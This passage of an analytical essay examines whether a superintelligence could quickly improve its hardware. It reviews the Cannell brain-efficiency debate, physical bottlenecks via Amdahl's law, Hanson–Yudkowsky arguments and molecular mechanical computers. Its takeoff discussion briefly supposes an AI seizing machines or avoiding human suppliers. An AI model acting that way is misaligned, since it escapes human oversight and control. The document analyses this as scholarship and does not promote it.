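Cannell's treatment of wires drew the most criticism. Landauer's analysis already implied that moving a bit has no minimum energy, and DaemonicSigil illustrated this with a full hard drive drifting through space. The drive carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving. Cannell had made an exception for light and superconducting wires, but he considered superconductors impractical and light too bulky for the short connections inside a chip, because its wavelength is about a thousand times an electron's. DaemonicSigil replied that these were judgements about engineering problems, which future inventors might solve, and not limits set by thermodynamics.

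In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes (2023) argued that the tile model is wrong even for ordinary metal wires. Copying a bit onto a cell that might hold either value does release heat, because four possible combinations of the two cells become two. If a wire were a row of cells that each copied their neighbour, its losses would grow with the number of cells. But when the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the rest of the wire follows practically at once. No part of the wire ever holds a different bit from the rest, so no copying takes place.

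Byrnes uses the standard account, in which the energy goes into charging the wire and grows with the square of the voltage. For a present-day chip, this gives about 100 femtojoules per millimetre, which is at the top of Cannell's range. Byrnes and Cannell agree about today's chips but disagree about whether the energy per millimetre can fall.

Byrnes thinks physics would let the energy used to send signals through wires fall a long way. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the thermal noise in a wire. Chips use the same voltage for transistors and wires because that is much easier. The wire voltage is therefore about 700 times higher than it needs to be, and the energy about 500,000 times higher.

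To use that room, engineers would need either a tiny voltage converter at every transistor or a new kind of switch that works at around a millivolt. Byrnes describes several candidates. One is a converter made of two blocks that change shape under voltage, so that a small voltage on the first squeezes the second, which then produces a larger voltage. A group at IBM worked on it and seems to have given up. Another is a mechanical switch whose moving arm carries hundreds of electron charges, so that even a small voltage exerts enough force to move it against thermal noise. Byrnes considers at least some of these ideas physically sound but is "not particularly holding [his] breath" for commercial chips that use them.

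Cannell's best evidence for the tiles was how well they fitted the data. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, he calculated that one electron charge per volt per tile implies a capacitance of 1.3 × 10^-10 farads per metre. A critic had just calculated the same number from the geometry of a cable. Cannell put the chance of a coincidence at essentially zero. Byrnes thinks it is a coincidence, and a less surprising one than it looks, because simple formulas built from the same physical constants often give similar values. A commenter on Byrnes's post also checked the engineering papers behind Cannell's model. They describe the densest possible processor, in which each switch passes its output to about four others. The energy in the model is used to make those copies, and the same engineers use the ordinary capacitance formula for longer wires.

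### The coaxial cable

The most concrete test came from a commenter called spxtr, whose calculation appears in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). It uses the published specifications of a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long:

1. Put 1 watt of signal into one end, using a bandwidth of 5 gigahertz. About 94 milliwatts come out of the other end, and the cable turns the remaining 906 into heat. (The quoted loss of 10.9 decibels actually leaves 81 milliwatts, which barely changes the result.)
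2. Thermal noise in that bandwidth, at the cable's maximum temperature of about 100 °C, is kT × 5 GHz, or 2.5 × 10^-11 watts.
3. Claude Shannon's formula for the most information a noisy channel can carry is B log2(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth, S the received signal power and N the noise power. Here it gives about 160 gigabits per second.
4. Dividing 0.906 watts by 160 gigabits per second and by 100 metres gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

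Cannell's lower figure for wires was about 10, more than 150 times as much. Even with a hundred times more noise, the result rises only slightly, and with a far worse cable that loses 50 decibels, it still doesn't quite double.

Shannon's formula gives a ceiling that no working transmitter and receiver would reach, but working equipment also beats Cannell's figure. An early commenter on *Brain Efficiency* noted that 10-gigabit Ethernet sends data both ways over 100 metres of copper with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, including the electronics.

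The cable shows that the tile model isn't a general law about metal wires, but it doesn't show how to improve a chip. A long cable carries many pulses at once, and each pulse charges only the stretch it is passing through. A 5-gigahertz wave is several centimetres long, which is longer than nearly any wire on a chip, so a chip has to charge the whole wire for each bit.

In the comments on Byrnes's post, Cannell replied that he regretted the word "fundamental" and now defended a trade-off between size, speed and energy. Large signals such as radio waves use less energy per millimetre but don't fit in nanometre-sized parts. He pointed out that thin nerve fibres and chip wires use similar energy per bit per nanometre, although evolution and engineers arrived there separately. That is a reasonable point, but the switches may explain the similarity. Ion channels and transistors both open and close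 in response to a voltage, which has to be large enough to overcome thermal noise. It is about 70 millivolts in neurons and 500 in transistors, and both brains and chips charge their wires to the voltage their switches need. If the switches are the cause, a better switch would remove the limit.

### The prize contest

Much of this argument took place in a contest that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced in April 2023 in a post titled *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. Cannell's analysis had impressed him, and he was puzzled that so few people had discussed it, but he admitted that he could not judge whether it was correct. The post drew over a hundred detailed comments.

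In July he named DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Ege Erdil as winners in the award post. Each received $150, and Cannell supplied part of the money. Erdil, who later that year published the estimate of CMOS limits with Ho and Besiroglu, won for pressing both sides to state exactly where they disagreed. He had also been the first to suggest working out the heat loss of a real cable, although he doubted that it would break Cannell's bound. The post reprinted spxtr's calculation but did not list spxtr as a winner.

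Gietelink Oldenziel had given a talk on Cannell's perspective. He later became "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He stressed that he had judged as a layman and had rewarded new technical arguments, whatever they implied about takeoff. His change of mind is therefore weak evidence about the physics, and the cable calculation is better because anyone can check it.

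### What counts as an operation

Even with the physics settled, estimates of the brain's efficiency depend on how much computation it is assumed to do. Yudkowsky's factor of half a million would follow if a 20-watt brain erased about 10^16 bits a second. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) instead assumes 6 × 10^18 high-precision operations a second at 128 bits each, about 60,000 times as many bits. The Landauer minimum for that is 2.4 watts, which would put the brain within a factor of 1.3 of the limit, since the paper assigns about 3 watts to computing and communication. No measurement of neurons supports such a count, which is thousands of times higher than Cannell's. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only if they state what the system includes and which energy uses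 they count.

Measurements of energy give steadier numbers. In blowflies, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues found that one bit of visual information takes about 5 × 10^-14 joules, a result reported in *Brain activity and cognition*. That is some 17 million times the Landauer limit. For mammals, the review *Information thermodynamics* (2024) puts synaptic transmission at about 2 × 10^8 kT per minute when neurons fire five times a second, or around 700,000 kT per spike. (This must be the figure for something like a single synapse, because a whole neuron uses over ten thousand times more.)

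Both sides could cite that last number. If a synapse passes on a single bit, it uses about a million times the Landauer limit, which is close to what Yudkowsky said. If it performs an 8-bit analog multiplication, it uses only about three times Cannell's minimum. The power figures in *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence*, 0.1 watts for computing in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, also fit Cannell's argument fairly well.

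Neither reading shows how much of this activity thinking requires. A commenter on the award post pointed out that a chip's FLOP rate measures how many pairs of numbers it can multiply each second, which is useful outside the chip. A rate of synaptic operations describes the brain's internal workings. Even if each operation were as efficient as possible, a different design might reach the same conclusions with far fewer of them. Cannell's energy budget can't rule that out, so he has to rely on his separate argument about software.

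### Conventional computing only

In response to these replies, Cannell said that he had always meant conventional computing, in which circuits erase bits and throw away the energy of each signal. He agreed in the comments on DaemonicSigil's post that he should say so more carefully. He also believed Yudkowsky had meant conventional computing, since it would be odd to complain about pumping ions in a comparison with reversible machines. But Yudkowsky's words were "the thermodynamic limit", and his estimate of half a million is defensible if they are taken literally.

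Critics answered that the narrower claim could not support the conclusion about takeoff. Cannell disagreed, comparing himself to someone who calculates that a particular bomb test will not ignite the atmosphere and who needn't prove that no future technology could. He was arguing against a scenario in which an AI on ordinary chips rewrites its own code, becomes vastly more efficient and soon builds nanotechnology. One commenter replied that better code has nothing to do with the thermodynamic efficiency of the chips it runs on.

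Cannell's position holds up fairly well for conventional chips. He put the room for improvement left in 2021 at 10 to 100 times. Ho and colleagues later used a different method and calculated 50 to 1,000 times, which overlaps with his range, although their central estimate of about 200 is above it. By his count, the brain does 10^13 to 10^14 multiplications per joule at 10 watts. The best chips peak at about 1.3 × 10^13 FP4 operations per joule, so they have already reached the bottom of that range, though at lower precision. The CMOS ceiling calculated by Ho and colleagues, adjusted to 8 bits, is 12 to 120 times the brain's efficiency. Conventional silicon could therefore still become far more efficient than the brain, but it could not deliver anything like a millionfold gain.

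A leap of that size would need hardware outside Cannell's analysis, such as low-voltage switches, reversible circuits or the reversible mechanical computers that Drexler and Merkle proposed. He argues only briefly against such hardware, on the grounds that almost nobody works on reversible computing and engineers have not agreed that it is viable. That is a reason to expect slow progress from human researchers, but a much weaker reason to expect it from a superintelligence. A superintelligence could assign as many researchers to the problem as its computers could run and, as another commenter observed, would need only one of these routes to work.

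## The case that physical work sets the pace

A superintelligence that put a million researchers to work on low-voltage switches would still have to make and test them, and faster thinking wouldn't speed up the furnaces and measuring instruments. Most writers who stress this don't dispute the physics, and some expect AI to far outthink people, but they doubt that all this thinking would produce working machines within days or months.

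### What faster thinking does to a project

Let s be the share of a project's time that thinking cannot shorten, and let k be how many times faster the thinking gets. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be sped up. If thinking becomes 10,000 times faster, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and s is 0.2, the speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.00008), or about five. A project that would take people twenty years then takes four, because the sixteen years of thinking shrink to 14 hours but the four years of physical work remain. If s is only 0.01, the project goes about 99 times faster and takes 74 days.

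| Share s | Speed-up if k = 100 | Speed-up if k = 10,000 | Twenty-year project, k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10 years |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4 years |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 | 2 years |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 | 74 days |
| 0.001 | 91 | 909 | 8 days |

When s is 0.1 or more, it hardly matters whether thinking gets 100 or 10,000 times faster. The twenty-year project can finish in about a week only if it contains no more than about a week of unavoidable physical work. The formula also assumes that thinking and physical work take turns. If they overlap, the gain is smaller, because experiments that used to run while people thought can start to cause delays.

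Yudkowsky reasoned the same way during the 2008 debate. He told Hanson that automating one operation in a factory is only a marginal improvement while people still control the others. He estimated that science could go at least a thousand times faster, but limited the claim to "the cognitive part of the process". The two sides can therefore agree on the formula and disagree about s.

### What thinking cannot hurry

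Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a useful list of what might go into s. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He names five things that would still hold them back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and Amodei says hardware and materials science have similar limits. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
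- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic. Small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power barely extends a forecast.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, including the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

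Amodei expects such an AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. In the formula, this tenfold speed-up gives an s of about 0.1. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year but open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. The two views are consistent because he assumes a fixed delay. Experiments and hardware designs take a certain time and need a certain number of rounds, but many projects can go through those rounds at once.

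His estimate may not carry over to computers. It rests on discoveries such as gene editing. He thinks most of these discoveries are independent of each other, and researchers could have made some of them years earlier. The stages that lead to Drexler's machines depend on each other, which makes s larger. However, hardware needs no animal experiments or clinical trials.

Amodei has since become more definite about AI improving itself. In a later essay, which Lockwood quotes, he writes that AI may be only one or two years from building its own next generation. This is consistent with the 2024 list, because he already thought that AI would probably help create more powerful AI, and that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit the effect.

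In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. Two of them had set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. The 2026 piece criticises people who expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles easily, and it links to Amodei's essay as an example. That is a little unfair, since Amodei includes human constraints in his own list of obstacles.

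Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. The argument is weaker for computing hardware. A new drug has to pass through regulators, hospitals and doctors, while a more efficient processor needs only a few large buyers. An AI that built hardware for its own use wouldn't need buyers, but it would still depend on suppliers, construction crews and permits unless it could replace or avoid them.

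Kapoor and colleagues also report that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. This is a reason to doubt that present AIs have a high k in research, but a superintelligence would by definition be able to do such research.

### Can one project do everything?

Hanson's main objection in 2008 was more about who makes progress than how fast. He imagined a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses them to make better ones, and keeps doing this in private until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build such tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made the team radically more productive,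 even at improving tools.

Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in feedback, because too little of what Engelbart's team produced made the team better at producing more. Copies of an AI could also form a large community of makers, but some of the small insights come from using a tool, so they have to wait until the machine is built.

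Hanson made a similar point about Drexler's factories in a 1999 essay. A factory that supplies nearly all its own needs has to automate everything, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors. He expected factories to become more precise and automated slowly. Even with full automation, production need not all happen in one place, because different groups could automate different steps and ship parts to each other. Large plants also often have lower costs per unit. In processing bulk materials, output grows with the volume of the equipment while cost grows roughly with its surface area, so doubling the output raises the cost by only about 59%.

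Yudkowsky offered computing as a counterexample, since most computers did their own calculations on general-purpose processors instead of sending them to distant specialised machines. He admitted that this proved nothing. AI has since moved largely to specialised chips in big data centres, which fits Hanson's picture better. Yudkowsky also thought it very plausible that automation in nanotechnology would increase gradually, as it had in DNA sequencing.

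Hanson's argument is strongest against the idea of a single AI that builds everything alone. It doesn't rule out a quick leap by a whole economy of AIs, and he took very fast growth seriously. In his account, growth had made a sudden, lasting jump only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thought this record suggested watching for another jump within a century, one that would take several years and make growth 100 to 1,000 times faster. Yudkowsky summed up Hanson's scenario as an economy that doubles every month instead of every sixteen years. That economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and it would probably develop better chips along the way.

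### Do problems get harder faster than minds get smarter?

Even the thinking might not speed up as much as expected. The novelist Ramez Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that most interesting problems become much harder as they grow. Computing power per dollar has increased by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet exact calculations from quantum mechanics are still impractical for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximations take time that grows with the square of the system's size.

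Naam then supposes that designing minds follows the same square law. Let a human team have intelligence 1 and build an AI of intelligence 2. If a mind's capacity for design work is proportional to its intelligence I, the next generation has intelligence

I_next = 2√I.

The AI of intelligence 2 builds one of intelligence 2.83, a gain of about 40%. That AI then builds one of 3.36, a gain of 19%. The gains keep shrinking, and the series levels off at 4, twice the intelligence of the first AI.

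The result depends heavily on the exponent. If difficulty grows as intelligence to the power p, the ceiling is 2^(p/(p−1)), which is 8 for p = 1.5 and 2,048 for p = 1.1. Naam allows for a takeoff if difficulty grows almost linearly, but nobody has measured p for the design of minds. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, similarly compared the whole question to the Drake equation for alien civilisations, whose terms nobody knows precisely.

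Naam's other main example is Intel, where tens of thousands of people used probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. This loop helped drive Moore's law, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. The feedback was weak, though, for the reason Yudkowsky gave. The designers were people and didn't run on the chips, so their thinking remained part of s.

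A post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) offers similar evidence from chess. The ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, even though computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that diminishing returns can still have large effects. Chess programs improved along a straight line that ran past the best human players. By their ratings, the leading program of 2016 should score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and win 99.8% of five-game matches. An AI also seldom needs an exact solution. By 2007 a program had found a route through 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible. AlphaFold largely solved protein folding, another of Naam's examples of a hard problem, by learning from known structures rather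 than simulating the physics exactly. A takeoff also doesn't require endless growth, as long as growth stops well above the human level.

Gwern also objects that Naam gives every generation the same amount of computation. Without that assumption, the ceiling disappears. Under the square law, each doubling of intelligence takes twice as much computation as the one before, which is difficult but not impossible. This makes the supply of computers more important. An AI could rent or seize existing machines at first, but later doublings would require manufacturing more chips or better ones.

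Fast approximations have a similar drawback. Naam warns that they may be wrong, and a designer who can't trust a calculation has to test the result. His argument makes a better case that experiments will still be necessary than that intelligence would soon stop growing, which it doesn't prove.

### Shrinking the slow share

The general reply to all these doubts is that s is not fixed. A clever designer would use its fast thinking to reduce the physical work. It could choose experiments that answer several questions at once, run more of them in parallel, or pick a device that existing factories can make. Amodei expects that intelligence will, over time, find ways around most of the limits he describes. Kapoor and colleagues say that finding a bottleneck is only the starting point, and that researchers should next ask how drug testing could become faster.

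A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei machines of loving grace* argues that nanotechnology, if it is possible, would remove the limit on the rate of experiments. If it isn't possible, the commenter argues, humanlike robots could still speed up physical experiments at least tenfold.

Nanotechnology can't speed up the experiments that lead to the first nanotechnology, although each stage might help with the next. Robots could speed up even those first experiments, but someone has to build the robots beforehand. In the twenty-year project with four years of physical work, robots that worked ten times as fast would cut those four years to about five months. If it took a year to build and install the robots, the project would take about 17 months. That is about 14 times as fast as people could manage, but still much longer than a few days.

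How far s can fall for computing hardware depends on facts that people can largely check:

- how many rounds of building and testing earlier devices needed, counting only rounds that had to wait for the previous result;
- how long each round took, and how much of that time went on queues and human decisions;
- how often a design that works in simulation also works the first time someone builds it;
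- how many rounds the best experimenters save compared with average ones on the same problem;
- how long it takes to build the machines that make the hardware, and how much money and priority have shortened that time in the past.

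## How a molecular mechanical computer would work and what it would dissipate

Nobody has built a molecular mechanical computer, but designers have described the parts of one in enough detail to calculate how much energy they would lose. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, calls Drexler's rod logic perhaps the best characterised of these designs. A later design replaces rod logic's sliding rods with hinged links and is expected to lose much less energy.

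### Rods that block one another

A logic rod is about a nanometre wide, has knobs along its length, and slides between two positions, which stand for 0 and 1. A second rod crosses it at right angles. If a knob on the first rod sits in the path of a knob on the second, the second rod cannot move until the first slides out of the way.

Rods that block one another can form a logic gate. In one design, an output rod crosses two input rods, each of which blocks it when set to 0. When a spring pulls on the output rod, it moves only if both inputs are 1. If a moved output rod counts as 0 and an unmoved one as 1, this is a NAND gate, and engineers can build any logic function from NAND gates. Sliding a blocking rod into place takes little force, but the rod can then resist a much stronger pull, so signals do not weaken from gate to gate. Drexler's gate would occupy about 16 cubic nanometres.

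Memory needs a different device. In a simplified version of Drexler's register, a ball sits at one end of a short track or the other, with a barrier between them. Overwriting the stored bit takes four steps:

1. The barrier drops, and thermal motion makes the ball wander over the whole track. The old bit is gone.
2. A rod with a spring pushes the ball to the 0 end. This takes about kT ln 2 of work, which turns into heat.
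3. To store a 0, the barrier simply rises again. To store a 1, an input rod first pushes the ball to the other end, compressing the spring, and then the barrier rises.
4. The spring rod withdraws and gives back the energy stored in the spring.

A gate that erased one bit per cycle would also lose kT ln 2, or about 0.7 kT. Rod logic avoids this loss by undoing its steps. The rods slide into place one after another, and a register copies the answer. The rods then return in reverse order, so that each spring returns its energy to the drive. If a blocking rod moved away too early, the rod behind it would snap forward and turn that energy into heat. Freitas reports that reversing the steps this way would cut the loss in Drexler's design to about 0.003 kT per gate per cycle.

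### What a rod-logic processor would use

Drexler's example processor has a million gates and 10,000 registers in a cube about 400 nanometres wide. Running at 1 gigahertz, it would carry out a billion instructions a second on 60 nanowatts, or about 10^12 watts per cubic metre. Its efficiency would be 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per joule, which Freitas rounds to 10^16. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) says he could not find the calculation behind the 10^16 in Drexler's book, but the figure can be derived from the processor's speed and power.

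A million gates at 0.003 kT each use 13 nanowatts. If every register erases a bit in every cycle at the Landauer limit, the registers use another 29 nanowatts. Other parts presumably account for the rest of the computer's power use.

Per joule, Drexler's processor would carry out only about 3.5 instructions for every FP4 operation done by a silicon chip at Ho and colleagues' CMOS ceiling. This ratio understates rod logic's advantage, because each instruction involves a general-purpose processor with a million gates, while a 4-bit multiplier needs only about a hundred. A hundred rod-logic gates would lose 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, and erasing ten bits afterwards would add 2.9 × 10^-20. A multiplier built from Drexler's parts would therefore manage about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, some 7,000 times the CMOS ceiling, and nearly all of its losses would come from erasing bits.

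### Links, joints and locks

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2019) describes a computer with no sliding parts. Its basic unit is a parallelogram of stiff links with a joint at each corner. The bottom link is fixed, and the two side links can stand upright for 0 or lean over for 1. An extra link between top and bottom swings with the side links if it matches their length and angle, and otherwise jams the parallelogram.

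The "lock" uses this jamming. It consists of two parallelograms, one above the other, with a link connecting them. When both are at 0, the connecting link is parallel to the sides of both. When the upper parallelogram moves to 1, the link tilts with the upper sides and is no longer parallel to the lower ones, so the lower parallelogram jams. A lock can therefore be at (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1), but never at (1,1). To change from (1,0) to (0,1), it has to go back through (0,0).

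A "balance" is a bar with a joint at each end and one in the middle, like the beam of a pair of scales. A push on the middle moves whichever end is free. If each end is attached to a lock and one lock is jammed, the push is transmitted through the other lock.

The NAND gate combines locks and balances. Each bit has two links, and it is 0 if one link moves and 1 if the other does. The inputs set the locks, and then a clock pushes the first balance. The push travels through more balances and locks along the only path left open. That path ends at the output link for 0 when both inputs are 1, and at the output link for 1 otherwise. Merkle and colleagues build memory from the same parts, using four cells and a four-phase clock to hold one bit. Running the clock backwards reverses the computation.

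This design also addresses a chemical objection to rod logic. Chemists worried that knobs pressed against one another would bond and stick. In the newer design, parts that need to touch are permanently joined and rotate around single chemical bonds.

### Friction in a single bond

*Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (Hogg, Moses and Allis, 2017) uses simulation to estimate how much energy such a joint loses. The simulated molecule has 10,345 atoms and consists of a small diamond rotor hanging inside a diamond housing. At each end, a pair of triple-bonded carbon atoms connects the rotor to the housing, and the single bonds on either side of the pair act as an axle.

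Hogg and colleagues set the rotor spinning at 100 radians per nanosecond, in a vacuum at 300 kelvin, and ran five simulations of 5 nanoseconds each. The rotor would take about 70 nanoseconds to slow down, so they measured small random changes in its spin instead. The jostling of the surrounding atoms causes both these changes and the friction, and the fluctuation-dissipation theorem of statistical physics relates the two. To check the method, they applied it to one carbon nanotube turning inside another, where friction is strong enough to measure directly. The fluctuations gave a damping rate of 0.45 per nanosecond, and direct measurement gave 0.40.

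The energy a joint loses when it turns through an angle φ in time t is

E = k_rd × φ^2 / t,

where k_rd is the drag coefficient, about 2.4 × 10^-35 kg m^2/s for this rotor. Merkle and colleagues take a turn of one radian at a clock speed of 100 megahertz, which allows 10 nanoseconds. The loss is 2.4 × 10^-27 joules per joint. They estimate about ten times as much for a whole lock, or six millionths of kT.

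This is somewhat too low, because their four-phase clock gives a joint a quarter of the cycle to turn and another quarter to turn back. Each movement is four times as fast as they assumed, and there are two of them, so the loss is eight times as large, or about 2 × 10^-25 joules per lock. The correction is tiny compared with kT, but it affects the group's best-known claim.

### Checking the published efficiency

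*Molecular Mechanical Computing Systems*, a 2016 technical report by the same group, gives a loss of 3.9 × 10^-26 joules per gate operation at 100 megahertz. It puts the efficiency of a whole computer at 10^12 GFLOPS per watt, where one GFLOPS is a billion floating-point operations per second. That is 10^-21 joules per floating-point operation, enough for about 25,000 gate operations at the assumed friction. A 64-bit multiplier needs roughly 25,000 gates if the number of gates grows with the square of the precision, so the claimed efficiency is consistent with that friction. However, the drag that Hogg and colleagues later calculated is about 4.4 times higher, which raises the loss to 1.7 × 10^-25 joules per gate operation. At that loss, 10^-21 joules is enough for only about 6,000 gate operations.

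Erasure is a bigger problem, because 10^-21 joules is only about a third of the heat released in erasing one bit. Even without friction, the computer could reach the published efficiency only if it erased no more than one bit for every three operations. To erase that little, it would have to undo whole programs, not just individual gates. At the published efficiency, it would beat the CMOS ceiling by a factor of about 200,000, or more after allowing for the higher precision. If it erased ten bits per operation, the factor would fall to about 7,000, the same as for rod logic, because erasure would again account for nearly all the loss.

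The table compares the loss per gate or lock with that of a transistor. It includes an early estimate for rod logic from a newsgroup post by Merkle (1989), *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10^-24 joules*, which assumed faster switching.

| | Energy lost per switch, gate or lock | In units of kT | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present transistor | 30–50 × 10^-18 J | 7,000–12,000 | gigahertz |
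| Transistor at the reliability limit | 4 × 10^-19 J | 100 | – |
| Rod logic, Merkle's 1989 estimate | 10^-21 J | 0.24 | 50 picoseconds per operation |
| Rod logic with steps undone in order | 1.3 × 10^-23 J | 0.003 | 1 gigahertz |
| Link-and-joint lock, friction only, corrected for timing | 2 × 10^-25 J | 0.00005 | 100 megahertz |

### Losses beyond the joints

The last row of the table counts only friction in the joints. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022) describe another loss in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*. Mechanical gates have to start and stop in every cycle, and the moving parts in earlier designs carry far more than kT of kinetic energy. A spring can recover only part of that energy. Their best comparison is the tiny vibrating arm of an atomic force microscope, which in a high vacuum loses between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its energy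 per radian of oscillation. They expect logic gates to lose a larger fraction.

Merkle and colleagues suppose that half the mass of their lock, 9 × 10^-22 kilograms, swings back and forth at up to 6.28 metres per second, which gives it a peak kinetic energy of 1.8 × 10^-20 joules, or about 4 kT. If it lost the same fraction of its energy per cycle as the microscope arm, each cycle would waste 10^-23 to 10^-22 joules, roughly 50 to 500 times the corrected joint friction. They chose high values for the mass and the distance, so the true loss could be lower.

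The drive faces a similar problem. As a joint turns, its energy rises and falls by about 0.2 kT. The machine can in principle recover this energy, but losing even 1% of it would dissipate over 3,000 times as much as the published figure for friction per joint. Merkle and colleagues suggest pairing joints so that one's energy falls as the other's rises. They leave the design of the clock, which would have to recover most of the energy, to future work.

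These losses are large compared with the friction but small compared with silicon's. If each gate takes ten locks and each 4-bit multiplication takes a hundred gates, the kinetic losses alone would limit the computer to 10^19 to 10^20 operations per joule, about 2,000 to 20,000 times the CMOS ceiling.

### Thermal noise and quantum limits

Critics also use the fluctuation-dissipation theorem to argue against rod logic. Drexler calculated how heat makes the rods vibrate, but they say he neglected the random sliding of each rod as a whole. Using his figure for friction, they calculate that a free rod would typically slide about 0.7 nanometres during a cycle, which is as far as it can go without causing an error.

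Defenders reply that the rods are constrained, because at the end of its travel each rod presses against a knob about as stiff as a chemical bond. Thermal motion strong enough to push a rod 0.7 nanometres out of place would also break carbon–carbon bonds, and molecules do not fall apart that way at room temperature. This is a good answer, but critics can still argue that the friction Drexler assumed is implausibly low.

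They make two points. A flawless block of diamond that is merely being squeezed and stretched at these frequencies would lose about as much energy as Drexler allows for his rods. Rods that slide and collide should lose perhaps a thousand times more. The other point is about quantum mechanics. To hold a rod within a distance Δx and correct its position at a rate B, a mechanism must exert a force that fluctuates by at least

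ΔF = ħB / (2Δx),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. For 0.07 nanometres and 100 gigahertz, this is about 10^-13 newtons. The critics calculate that this quantum noise is only a few times weaker than the thermal noise implied by Drexler's friction. In practical machines at room temperature, thermal noise is normally much stronger than quantum noise.

Quantum noise would not knock the rods out of place, because the forces that drive them are around a nanonewton, some 10,000 times stronger than the noise. But the noise does make the friction figure look doubtful. The link-and-joint design raises the same doubt, because for a lock, the energy lost multiplied by the time taken is about 2 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, close to ħ. Quantum mechanics allows this, since it limits how fast a system with a given energy can change but sets no minimum on the energy it loses.

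Rintamaki also writes that later research has found more kinds of friction than Drexler counted, though he does not say how much they add to the dissipation. He expects rod logic's main advantage to be its small size, not its energy efficiency.

If the critics are right about the factor of a thousand, a rod-logic gate would lose about 3 kT per cycle at 1 gigahertz. That is still about 30 times less than a transistor loses at its reliability limit, and the multiplier would do about 160 times as many operations per joule as the CMOS ceiling. But the processor would overheat unless it ran more slowly. If friction is proportional to speed, heating grows with the square of the clock rate, so slowing the clock to about 30 megahertz would bring the gates' power back to 13 nanowatts and their loss to 0.1 kT per cycle. The processor would then need about 30 times as many gates to do the same amount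 of computing.

### Errors in longer circuits

Seet and colleagues simulated a third design, with thermal noise included from the start. They represented clusters of atoms as beads and joined them into rigid parts, which rotating fields drove through air at up to 2.87 gigahertz. Since the beads do not correspond to particular molecules, the simulation tests the principle rather than a design a chemist could make. The work needed to overwrite a bit fell towards kT ln 2 as the clock slowed, and running the process backwards recovered about the same amount. The losses in the NAND gates also fell steadily as the clock slowed.

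A single NAND gate made no errors in 120,000 runs, even at four times room temperature in kelvin, but gates did make errors when the output of one directly pushed the next. At room temperature, a chain of two failed 4.6% of the time and a chain of three 12.9%, because the parts in a long chain act like springs in a row and give way too easily. Strengthening the signal after each gate and keeping the next gate disconnected until the signal was firm stopped the errors at room temperature, but each level of gates then needed its own clock signal.

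A large computer needs error rates far lower than thousands of runs can reveal. The runs at high temperature allow a rough estimate. If errors follow the usual e^(-E/kT), an error rate p at six times room temperature becomes p^6 at room temperature:

- A single gate failed at most 0.02% of the time at six times room temperature, which suggests about 10^-22 at room temperature. A million gates at 1 gigahertz would make an error every few months.
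- In a chain of four gates, the worst failed 0.6% of the time, which suggests 5 × 10^-14, or about 50 errors a second in the same machine.
- The best version of a half-adder, a circuit of three NAND gates that adds two bits, failed up to 0.2% of the time at three times room temperature. That suggests 10^-8, or millions of errors a second.

The extrapolation is crude, and stiffer parts or more boosters would reduce errors. Boosters had already cut the half-adder's errors sharply, although each set made the circuit 17 to 20% slower. Still, the trend suggests that how well a single gate works in isolation is a poor guide to a processor's reliability.

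### Heat, radiation and slow clocks

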